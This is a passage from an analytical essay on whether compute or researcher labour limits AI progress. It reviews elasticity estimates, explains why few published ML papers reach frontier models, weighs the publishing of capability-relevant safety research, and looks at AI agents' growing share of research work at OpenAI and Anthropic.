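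The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. The outcome is research compute per employee, with research compute set to training compute divided by three, and training compute is also an explanatory variable. The estimated elasticity therefore depends only on how headcounts varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Any error in the training figures also appears on both sides, which can push the estimate down towards zero even if raw compute is the right input.

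Denain and Wu's later figures cast doubt on the ratio. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on the final runs of its released models, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. An error of the same size in every year would only change the constant, so it would not matter. But if companies used to devote a larger share of their compute to experiments, research compute grew more slowly than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and 2.58 is too high.

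The other data are also weak. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, and to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1, which makes the inputs complements instead of substitutes.

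### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

The researcher Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, starts from a different question, which is how fast software could improve with unlimited researchers and today's compute. With equal weights and an elasticity below 1, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this value would cap software progress at about six times its present speed. The other economic estimates he has heard of imply caps of roughly 2 to 100 times the present speed.

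Davidson thinks a cap below 10 is implausible for AI, and one below 30 is doubtful. With unlimited skilled labour, an AI company could optimise every part of its software, work out much better ideas before testing them, and stop each experiment as soon as the result was clear. The owner of a washing machine factory has no comparable options. But this is a judgement about the point in dispute, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in the low cap.

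Davidson's doubts about applying the manufacturing studies are more persuasive. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, while forecasts about AI research extend the formula to increases of a thousandfold or more. The studies also measured the effect of having more workers, not better ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster, a large gain from research taste and other skills with no increase in headcount.

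Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods. If a factory's workforce doubles overnight, the new workers get in each other's way, but managers can eventually reorganise production to make use of them. Davidson expects research to adapt in the same way, and quickly if the new workers are fast-thinking AI systems. They could turn to the work that needs the least compute, such as writing software that helps a model use tools. This might only postpone the problem, because such work could run out.

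Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. One objection is that experiments need to use models close to the best ones, which are trained with the same improvements. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But he is unsure how far the number has fallen within individual companies. A commenter pointed out that a company could multiply its budget by 100 and still put half of its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of its largest run.

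By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI could have afforded many more than that in 2024. The $4.5 billion it didn't spend on final runs would have paid for about 9,000 experiments, each at a thousandth of the final runs' combined cost, but only nine at the full combined cost. So OpenAI was short of near-frontier experiments only if "near" means close to full size. Steady software progress is also weaker evidence than Davidson suggests, because some of it probably came from growing training runs, which made scale-dependent innovations more valuable.

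Another commenter objected to the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, a shortage of researchers should have nearly stopped progress by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Davidson agreed that this counts against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute.

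He conceded that the objection is weaker if the real input is near-frontier experiments. Their number has changed little or fallen slightly, while labour has grown perhaps tenfold after adjusting for duplicated work and the lower quality of later hires. An elasticity of about 0.7 would then mean that experiments had become scarcer without stopping progress, which he called "roughly realistic". That elasticity is the manufacturing figure, with its cap of six, that he had argued against.

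Davidson considers one thought experiment the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. It supposes a company with OpenAI's chips but staff who think ten times more slowly than people and are at best as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better staff stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present employees. A defender of the cap can reply that OpenAI's researchers already ask for more compute, while the slow staff could not use all the compute they had. Davidson doubts this reply because the slow company could use its spare chips to search through many designs automatically.

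He settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and says the choice within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with equal weights, a 1,000-fold increase in labour already gives about 10 times the effort at the lower end and 32 times at the upper end. A threefold difference in speed would matter a great deal to anyone preparing for the results.

### How much compute successful ideas needed

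In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models their developers built on. He estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper behind each innovation. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, roughly a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute.

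Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody has to train a whole model to find out whether it still learns as well. Such ideas can still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed in training among many chips, took very few operations, but its developers tested it on hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

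For the other innovations, the compute used in development grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Compute became only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so researchers were also spending more. But the training compute of notable models grew faster, about 4.1-fold a year. At these rates, the experiments that introduced a typical innovation would shrink about 11-fold every five years relative to a notable training run. This is some evidence that researchers do not need to run their first tests of an idea at a fixed fraction of frontier scale.

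Barnett then asked how many of the ideas researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. Either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips would have allowed about half of them. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If anything, he thinks these figures overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner.

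This conclusion is much too strong if it refers to the whole process of improving a frontier model. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers. He left out failed experiments, including those on ideas that never worked, and most of the later tests of whether an idea still helped in larger models, though some papers include large tests of their own. He acknowledges these omissions and describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used.

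The omissions could be enormous. At the chip prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assume, the transformer paper's experiments would cost about $100 today, and the compute used to train GPT-2 would cost about $4,000. In 2024, OpenAI spent around a million times the GPT-2 figure on R&D compute other than final training runs. Some of the difference paid for synthetic data and other work, but much of it must have gone to finding out which ideas fail and which still work at scale. Under a strict cap on compute, researchers could still have invented the transformer in 2017, but they couldn't have learned how large its advantage would become.

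Half of the ideas may also account for much more or much less than half of the gain. The catalogue counts the transformer and RMSNorm equally, though RMSNorm made training only about 9% more efficient in tests by Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer would have fitted easily under the GPT-2 cap, but the Chinchilla correction took many compute-heavy runs. If the trend in development compute continues, the median innovation among those that need substantial compute will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, around 500 times the cap. Barnett accepts that even a limit at that level might slow progress by then.

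### Five researchers on a 900-fold increase in labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips. The table compares the researchers' estimates of overall progress with the gain they expected from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible.

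| Researcher | Speed of overall progress | Speed-up of experiments from using smaller ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times at first, about 3 times over a longer period | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 times over a longer period | 15–20% |

Every estimate is far below 900. If the inputs have equal weights and progress is proportional to research effort, the answers correspond to elasticities from about 0.4 to just over 0.9. The researchers therefore treated compute and labour as complements, though most expected a higher ceiling than an elasticity of 0.5 would allow. If parallel work involves much duplication, their answers correspond to higher elasticities.

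Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They expected small experiments to speed up the most, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. Faster coding would help less with large runs, since researchers usually fix bugs at small scale first. One researcher added that small experiments are of limited use for methods that work only at large scale.

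Some work needs so little compute that the copies could do much more of it. The researchers mentioned finding better prompts, building software around a model to help it with long tasks, and fine-tuning many specialised versions. One suggested the copies could produce high-quality text for training the next model. Another expected a change as large as the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would bring it much sooner.

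Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a small and biased sample, and they answered before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The copies in the scenario had only the skills of existing employees, so the interviews do not test Davidson's claim about smarter researchers.

The interviewees also disagreed about how much better anyone could become at choosing experiments. One thought choosing almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", because results are noisy and past experiments are a limited guide to new ones. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If so, a company that could recognise more of them in advance would learn much more from the same chips.

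## Why most papers add little to frontier models

If a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, the same should be true of the papers that report them. Machine-learning researchers write tens of thousands of papers a year, many of which claim to improve on earlier methods. Developers of leading models appear to use very few of these improvements.

### Papers written and techniques used

Researchers post most of their papers to arXiv, a public server that does not require peer review. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* reports 136,823 new computer-science papers and another 15,395 from other fields that were also listed under computer science. These totals include subjects such as cryptography and databases. Contaldi (2026), a physicist who had an AI agent do most of the analysis, counted 5,730 papers listed under machine learning in September 2026, or 29% of that month's computer-science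 papers. At that share, the 2025 total would include about 45,000 machine-learning papers.

The number of peer-reviewed papers has grown too. Five leading AI conferences accepted about 2,445 papers in 2017 and about 19,800 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

By comparison, Barnett's catalogue of the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 has only 36 entries. One of the five conferences, ICLR, received 36,113 submissions between 2017 and 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026). That is about a thousand submissions for every technique, and many of the techniques first appeared elsewhere.

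This ratio shows that a typical paper does not directly supply a method for a leading open model. But it is not a success rate, because most papers were not written to supply one. Many machine-learning papers are about medical images, weather forecasts or robots. Others propose no new method. For example, *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) found 10,063 surveys of existing work among the computer-science papers posted from 2020 to 2024.

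The count of 36 is also too low. Barnett left out closed models and post-training, and counted only the paper that introduced each technique, not the earlier work behind it. He relied on developers to cite what they used, and developers are more likely to cite their own colleagues. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 techniques he lists for DeepSeek-V3.

Suppose that only a tenth of the ICLR submissions offered something a language-model developer could use, and that developers used five times as many techniques as Barnett found. Developers would then have used one technique for every 20 relevant submissions. The true ratio could be higher or lower, but even on these generous assumptions, most relevant papers go unused.

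### Weak baselines

Suppose a student invents an optimiser and reports that it trains a small language model twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. A developer would first want to know how well she tuned AdamW. Researchers naturally spend more effort tuning their own method, which can make it look better than AdamW even when it isn't. If she tries 20 settings for her optimiser and one for AdamW, and the results differ only by chance, her best result will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than AdamW's.

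Researchers have repeatedly found that new methods did not produce the improvements claimed for them. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* describes a 2018 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom of new architectures for language modelling. Papers had credited a series of improvements to these complex designs, but the gains came from better tuning. An LSTM hardly changed since 1997 beat them all when it was tuned as carefully. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent reinforcement learning papers and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed.

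Inventors of new optimisers had claimed that their methods trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by separately tuning AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training a small model up to twice as fast, which matches the largest gain claimed for a new optimiser. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models.

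They also found that comparing two optimisers partway through training can be misleading. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and this can change which one is ahead.

Comparison with a strong baseline can also be unfair to a new idea. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that established methods benefit from years of tuning, training recipes and software that a new method lacks. For example, neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many years after. A fair test of the student's optimiser would require tuning both methods equally well, but perhaps nobody yet knows how to tune hers.

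### Noise in small tests

A small test can also produce a gain by luck. Researchers who train reasoning models often report scores on the AIME mathematics competition, which has 15 questions per paper and two papers a year. One extra correct answer out of 30 raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, its score varies between attempts with a standard deviation of

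$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 points. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of nearly 12 points, so a single test of each could easily show a ten-point gain when the models are equally good. In practice the variation is often smaller, because a model nearly always solves some questions and nearly always fails others. Averaging over many attempts also reduces it, but that costs more compute.

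In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that models' scores on reasoning tests depended on the random seed, the wording of the prompt, the settings for generating text and even the hardware. When they retested published models under the same conditions, most of the reinforcement-learning methods improved scores only modestly, far less than originally claimed. Those gains were also less likely to carry over to new questions than gains from training on worked solutions.

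This is consistent with the large gains that companies get from reinforcement learning, because most of the retested methods started from small models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so there was less left to gain. But the retests mean that a company reading such a paper has little reason to trust the reported number, and has to use its own compute to find out whether the method helps.

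### Whether a result carries over to another model

The student's optimiser may really be 1.4 times as fast in a small model but still be of little use in a large one. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the speedup from the best optimisers shrank to about 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Those models are still much smaller than frontier models, and the trend might not continue. Moonshot trained a trillion-parameter model using a version of Muon, one of the best optimisers in the study, so at least one developer considered the gain worth having at that size.

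An improvement can also disappear when someone moves it to different code. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and measured pre-training loss and performance on tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions. Most did not meaningfully improve performance.

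Many of the exceptions were minor changes, were made by people who had used the same codebase, or needed more parameters or ran more slowly. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture of experts were among the changes that helped, and all three later appeared in leading open models, so the study was a reasonable guide to which ideas would last.

However, Narang and colleagues mostly kept the training settings that suited the original transformer. They reasoned that a change is less useful if people have to retune everything to benefit from it. Wen and colleagues found that copying settings from one optimiser to another makes the comparison unfair, and the same could be true of some architectures. A few of the changes that failed in 2021 might have worked with more tuning. Still, an engineer choosing among hundreds of papers can easily pass over an idea that needs a lot of tuning.

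### Overlap and engineering cost

When a developer tests the student's optimiser, the training recipe will already include many other improvements. If her optimiser helps mainly by keeping training stable, and better normalisation already does that, most of its remaining advantage may disappear. Overlapping gains do not multiply, as the ablations of transformer components showed. Academic papers often use older recipes as baselines, so they tend to overstate what a change would add to a current one.

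Even a real gain has to justify the expense and risk of adopting it. Suppose the optimiser reduces the number of training steps by a factor of 1.03, but each step takes 5% longer because its calculations run less efficiently on the chips. Training then takes about 2% longer overall. If the steps are no slower, the saving on a final training run costing $500 million would be about $15 million, enough to pay for a lot of engineering. But the new optimiser might also make the run fail. If it adds a 2% chance of losing the whole run, the expected loss is $10 million, most of the saving. Large tests can reduce this risk, but they also cost money.

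An idea therefore has to pass several tests. If 30% of relevant claims survive each of five independent tests, only about one in 400 survives all five, even though no single test is very strict. Developers can do better than chance by testing the most promising ideas first, but a field can still contain many sensible papers and few methods that end up in large models.

### What peer reviewers select

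Conference reviewers only partly agree on which papers merit acceptance. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this by giving 166 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 25.9% of them, according to Huang. If each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, it rejected roughly half of those the other accepted, compared with the three-quarters it would have rejected by choosing at random.

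Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference's programme, returned to the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between these scores and citations about seven years later. Among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying the best ones. The newsletter article *Conference Paper Choices Under Fire* concluded that the conference had failed to highlight its highest-impact research.

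The lack of correlation among accepted papers is partly to be expected, because reviewers had already rejected the papers with low scores. Similarly, if a basketball team accepts only tall people, height may predict little about which of its players are best, even though it matters a great deal in the sport.

Huang avoids this problem by studying both accepted and rejected ICLR submissions. For each paper, he used one vector to represent the earlier research it drew on and another to represent the later research that followed from it. He took a wider angle θ between the vectors to mean that the paper had redirected research more. His measure is 1 − cos θ, which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with this measure, and its average was nearly the same for accepted and rejected papers.

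This is weaker evidence about usefulness than it sounds. The measure covers only 62% of submissions, and those missing include many rejected papers that nobody reposted to arXiv. It also counts only citations from other ICLR papers. A paper can matter a great deal without changing the direction of research. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, an award-winning paper on the kind of model behind many image generators, built closely on earlier work and ranked only at the 26th percentile.

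Reviewers also reward some qualities that developers don't need. Lipton and Steinhardt say that reviewers' emphasis on technical novelty encourages authors to present complicated models and impressive mathematics. A senior colleague once told Lipton that his paper needed more equations. Yet the exceptions that Narang and colleagues found were often small changes, and RMSNorm simplifies an older method.

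Errors in a paper's theory can mislead researchers who want to build on that theory, but a developer needs only the method. The paper that introduced the Adam optimiser included a theorem about when it would reach the best solution. The theorem covered a simpler kind of problem than training a neural network, and its proof later turned out to be wrong, but Adam still became one of the most widely used optimisers in the field. Batch normalisation made networks easier to train, although Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation for its success was speculative and may have been wrong.

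Lipton and Steinhardt also complain that authors often combine several changes without doing ablations, when only one of them produced the improvement. This makes a paper less useful to developers, who must either adopt all the changes or run the ablations themselves.

### Correcting mistakes

A misleading paper can stay influential because few people have reason to correct it. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that conferences review and publish criticism of earlier work in the same way as new research. They say the main conferences have no procedure for attaching corrections to papers and cannot force authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance. Reviewers usually have only a few weeks, but finding and proving a deep flaw can take much longer. NeurIPS submissions grew tenfold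 in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, while the number of qualified reviewers grew far more slowly.

Other researchers have challenged several prize-winning papers. An award-winning paper at ICML 2022 claimed that training on a condensed dataset could protect people's privacy and still produce a good model. Carlini and colleagues replied that a standard older method performed better and that one of the assumptions in the proof was stronger than the result. In another case, a researcher found that the inventors of a new optimiser had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. He reported this only on Twitter, because he thought the research community would not value a paper about it.

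Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, since there is little peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques. They also wrote several of the critiques they cite, so they are not neutral. Their examples show that serious errors get published, but not how common those errors are.

A refutations track would probably help university researchers more than frontier developers, who test a method before spending heavily on it. A university group may not be able to afford a proper replication, so a published refutation could save it months. Developers would still benefit, because reliable refutations would leave them fewer ideas to test.

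### Citations and use

A few papers receive a large share of all citations. This is partly because people find papers through the references in other papers, so being cited makes a paper more likely to be cited again. Suppose three papers each start with 5 citations, and their totals grow by 20%, 50% and 100% a year. After seven years, they have about 18, 85 and 640 citations. The third paper's growth rate is five times the first's, but it ends up with about 36 times as many citations. Small differences in quality, timing or the authors' fame can therefore lead to large differences in citations.

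A long tail in citations therefore doesn't prove that usefulness is equally concentrated. Researchers also cite papers for reasons other than using their methods, such as needing a dataset, wanting a baseline to beat, or giving the same background citations as everyone else. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Even a published correction may attract little attention. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a critique with 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

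Developers can also use a method heavily without citing it. A company that keeps its training recipe secret doesn't cite the work behind it, and researchers stop citing ideas once they become standard practice. Barnett was right to choose techniques by whether developers had used them in a model rather than by citation count, even though his approach depended on developers disclosing what they used.

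### The case for ordinary papers

A paper that contributes nothing to frontier models may still be worth writing. Most researchers at AI companies learned to design experiments by doing academic work, much of which nobody uses directly. Someone who spends a year on a failed optimiser learns how to tune a baseline and how easily a result can mislead, and an employer benefits from that experience.

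Reporting a failed idea can also save other researchers from trying it. However, authors and conferences prefer positive results, so many failures are never published. Researchers learn more from studies like the one by Narang and colleagues, which reported dozens of disappointing results together.

Some ideas become useful years later, or for a different purpose. Lotfi and colleagues compare this to exaptation in biology, in which a trait that evolved for one function takes on another. For example, some jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals became part of the ear. In AI, researchers working on machine translation developed the attention mechanism that later became the basis of the transformer. DeepMind then adapted the same kind of architecture for AlphaFold 2. U-Net, a network designed in 2015 to outline objects in medical images, became a main component of image generators.

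Neural networks were unfashionable in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when support vector machines, another learning method, did better on the tests of the time. If the field had funded only the best-performing method, it might have lost the people who knew how to train neural networks before there was enough data and compute to make them work well.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) introduced a method in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The paper did not claim to produce better images than existing methods. A reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough", but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

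Lotfi and colleagues chose examples of unpromising work that became important, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often. They also don't show whether funding ten times as many ordinary papers would produce ten times as many such cases. Several of the ideas weren't obscure when they appeared. Attention, for example, quickly improved translation.

Ordinary papers could still be a good investment even if few succeed, as long as the successes are valuable enough to pay for the failures. Suppose a paper costs $100,000 in salaries and computing, and one paper in 1,000 contains a method that saves a large AI company 2% of its compute. A thousand papers would cost $100 million. OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 was about $17 billion, judging by Epoch AI's figures, so the method would save that company alone $340 million a year. These assumptions are illustrative, and the papers would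 cost more than they saved if one in 10,000 succeeded and the benefit lasted only a year.

More papers do not necessarily mean more useful ideas. In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month because of an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. Contaldi found that the surge in papers earlier that year was strongest in mathematics, and that the number of machine learning papers was only about 5% above its already steep trend. But if AI makes papers easier to write without making ideas easier to test, reviewers and developers will have to search through more papers to find the same number of good methods.

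### Secret methods

Developers once published many of the methods behind their best models, but they now disclose less. Google described the transformer in full in 2017, and competitors built on it. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the most capable systems are now the least transparent, and that companies increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Companies produce over 90% of the models that the report classifies as notable.

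The public record therefore understates how many useful ideas people have found, and probably how much those ideas help. The more valuable a method is, the more a company loses by revealing it to competitors. If companies publish their weaker ideas and keep the best ones, published papers will look less important than research as a whole. The small number of techniques traceable in open models therefore doesn't show that ideas contribute little to progress.

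Secrecy also makes academic papers less useful. Researchers who don't know the current recipe cannot test whether their ideas add to it, and may spend a year solving a problem that several companies have already solved. Some developers still publish their methods in detail, as DeepSeek has done in its reports and Meta did for Llama 3. But companies have little reason to publish their failures, so outsiders learn little about which ideas did not work, even from detailed reports.

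### Publishing safety research that might help capabilities

Some safety researchers worry that their own papers could help companies build more capable systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Much of the dispute is about mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a neural network to find out how it produces its outputs. Understanding a network better could help people detect dangerous behaviour, but it could also help them build more efficient networks.

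In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that publication should be decided case by case, depending on how much the work would help safety compared with capabilities. They recommended widely publishing work that has little potential to improve capabilities, and showing riskier work first to a small number of trusted people and organisations.

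A few papers produce most of the gains in capabilities, which supports publishing in most cases. An interpretability paper has to pass the same tests as any other before it improves a frontier model, and most will fail at least one. Publishing also clearly benefits safety, since other researchers can check the work, build on it and join the field. But one rare paper could speed up capabilities more than all the others combined, so knowing that a typical paper is harmless is not enough to decide whether to publish a particular one.

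One interpretability finding has influenced the design of new architectures. Researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. In 2022, the developers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, used a test based on this ability to identify a weakness in their type of network, then designed a layer to fix it. H3 did not replace the transformer, but it contributed to Mamba, a later design whose layers some developers now combine with attention. The effect on frontier models is unclear, and H3's developers might have found the weakness without the work on induction heads.

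Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a stronger example. Safety researchers helped develop it to make systems do what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that avoiding the technique would have left an easy improvement for others to find later, possibly causing a more sudden jump in capabilities. This is the counterfactual argument made earlier about the transformer, and it depends on how soon someone else would have developed the method.

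Others want more secrecy. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he supported interpretability research, but that researchers should stop sharing it openly if it gave them insights that could significantly advance capabilities. In *Please Stop Publishing Ideas/Insights/Research About AI* (2024), Tamsin Leake argued for keeping nearly all such work private, because it is hard to know which ideas will do more good than harm.

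The disagreement depends largely on whether people can recognise a dangerous paper before publication. Suppose that 2 papers in 1,000 would greatly advance capabilities, and that a reviewer catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average, she would flag 1.6 dangerous papers and 50 harmless ones, so about 97% of those she held back would be harmless. That could be acceptable if papers were held back for a few months of private discussion, as Hobbhahn and Chan proposed for risky work, but it would be much harder to accept if they stayed secret for good.

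The NeurIPS and ICLR results suggest that even this reviewer is optimistic, since conference reviewers were poor at predicting which papers would have the most influence. If safety researchers cannot tell which of their ideas would help capabilities, developers reading the papers will have trouble too, and will need to use compute to find out. This weakens the case for publishing almost nothing, which Leake could otherwise draw from the results.

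## What happens when AI systems supply much of the research labour

The five researchers who considered a 900-fold increase in labour were discussing an imaginary company. Real developers have since handed much of their research work to AI agents, models that run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, so agent labour had at least tripled in under three months. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is roughly 30% over the same period.

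The use of AI systems for much of the research labour is a partial test of the dispute over compute and ideas. Progress should now speed up if a shortage of researchers was holding AI back, but the extra labour should make little difference if too few experiments were the constraint.

However, the expected effect is small whether labour substitutes well or poorly for compute. Suppose an hour of an agent's work were as good as an hour of a researcher's, so that OpenAI's research labour had roughly quadrupled. If compute had a weight of three-quarters, as in the budgets of the two Chinese companies, research effort would rise 1.2-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 2. No current measure of progress is precise enough to distinguish between these two increases.

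The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025. Agents also run on chips, which a company must take from experiments or customers. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That share may have started close to zero, but OpenAI presumably thought the extra labour was worth more than the previous use of those chips.

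Agents are also better at writing code than at deciding what to investigate, so adding agents is not equivalent to adding human researchers. Nearly all the figures come from companies measuring themselves.

### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

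In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing of the questions, and how hard people find it to judge such things accurately.

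Faster coding can save a project no more than the time it would have spent on coding. If writing code took 30% of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would finish about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Some of the work AI does would also never have been done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic would probably not have had someone work on them for that long.

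Anthropic's broadest measure is an index of how far it has automated its research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026. Claude studied how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude rater scored their automation from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement).

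In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that at level 3, the AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

A small improvement can move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once, so the jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude's abilities changed. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster the company works. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast. The index doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up the work it doesn't lead, which is the larger question.

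By contrast, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling in the rate of progress attributable to AI. This counts against the idea that a fourfold gain in personal output makes the company progress four times as fast. It is much weaker evidence about whether labour can replace compute, because in the calculation for OpenAI, quadrupling labour less than doubled research effort even when labour and compute were good substitutes.

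### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide what to scale up.

By OpenAI's measurements, agents generally became more successful between January and July at tasks of varying difficulty. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, researchers are giving agents more work without the agents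 becoming much better at research.

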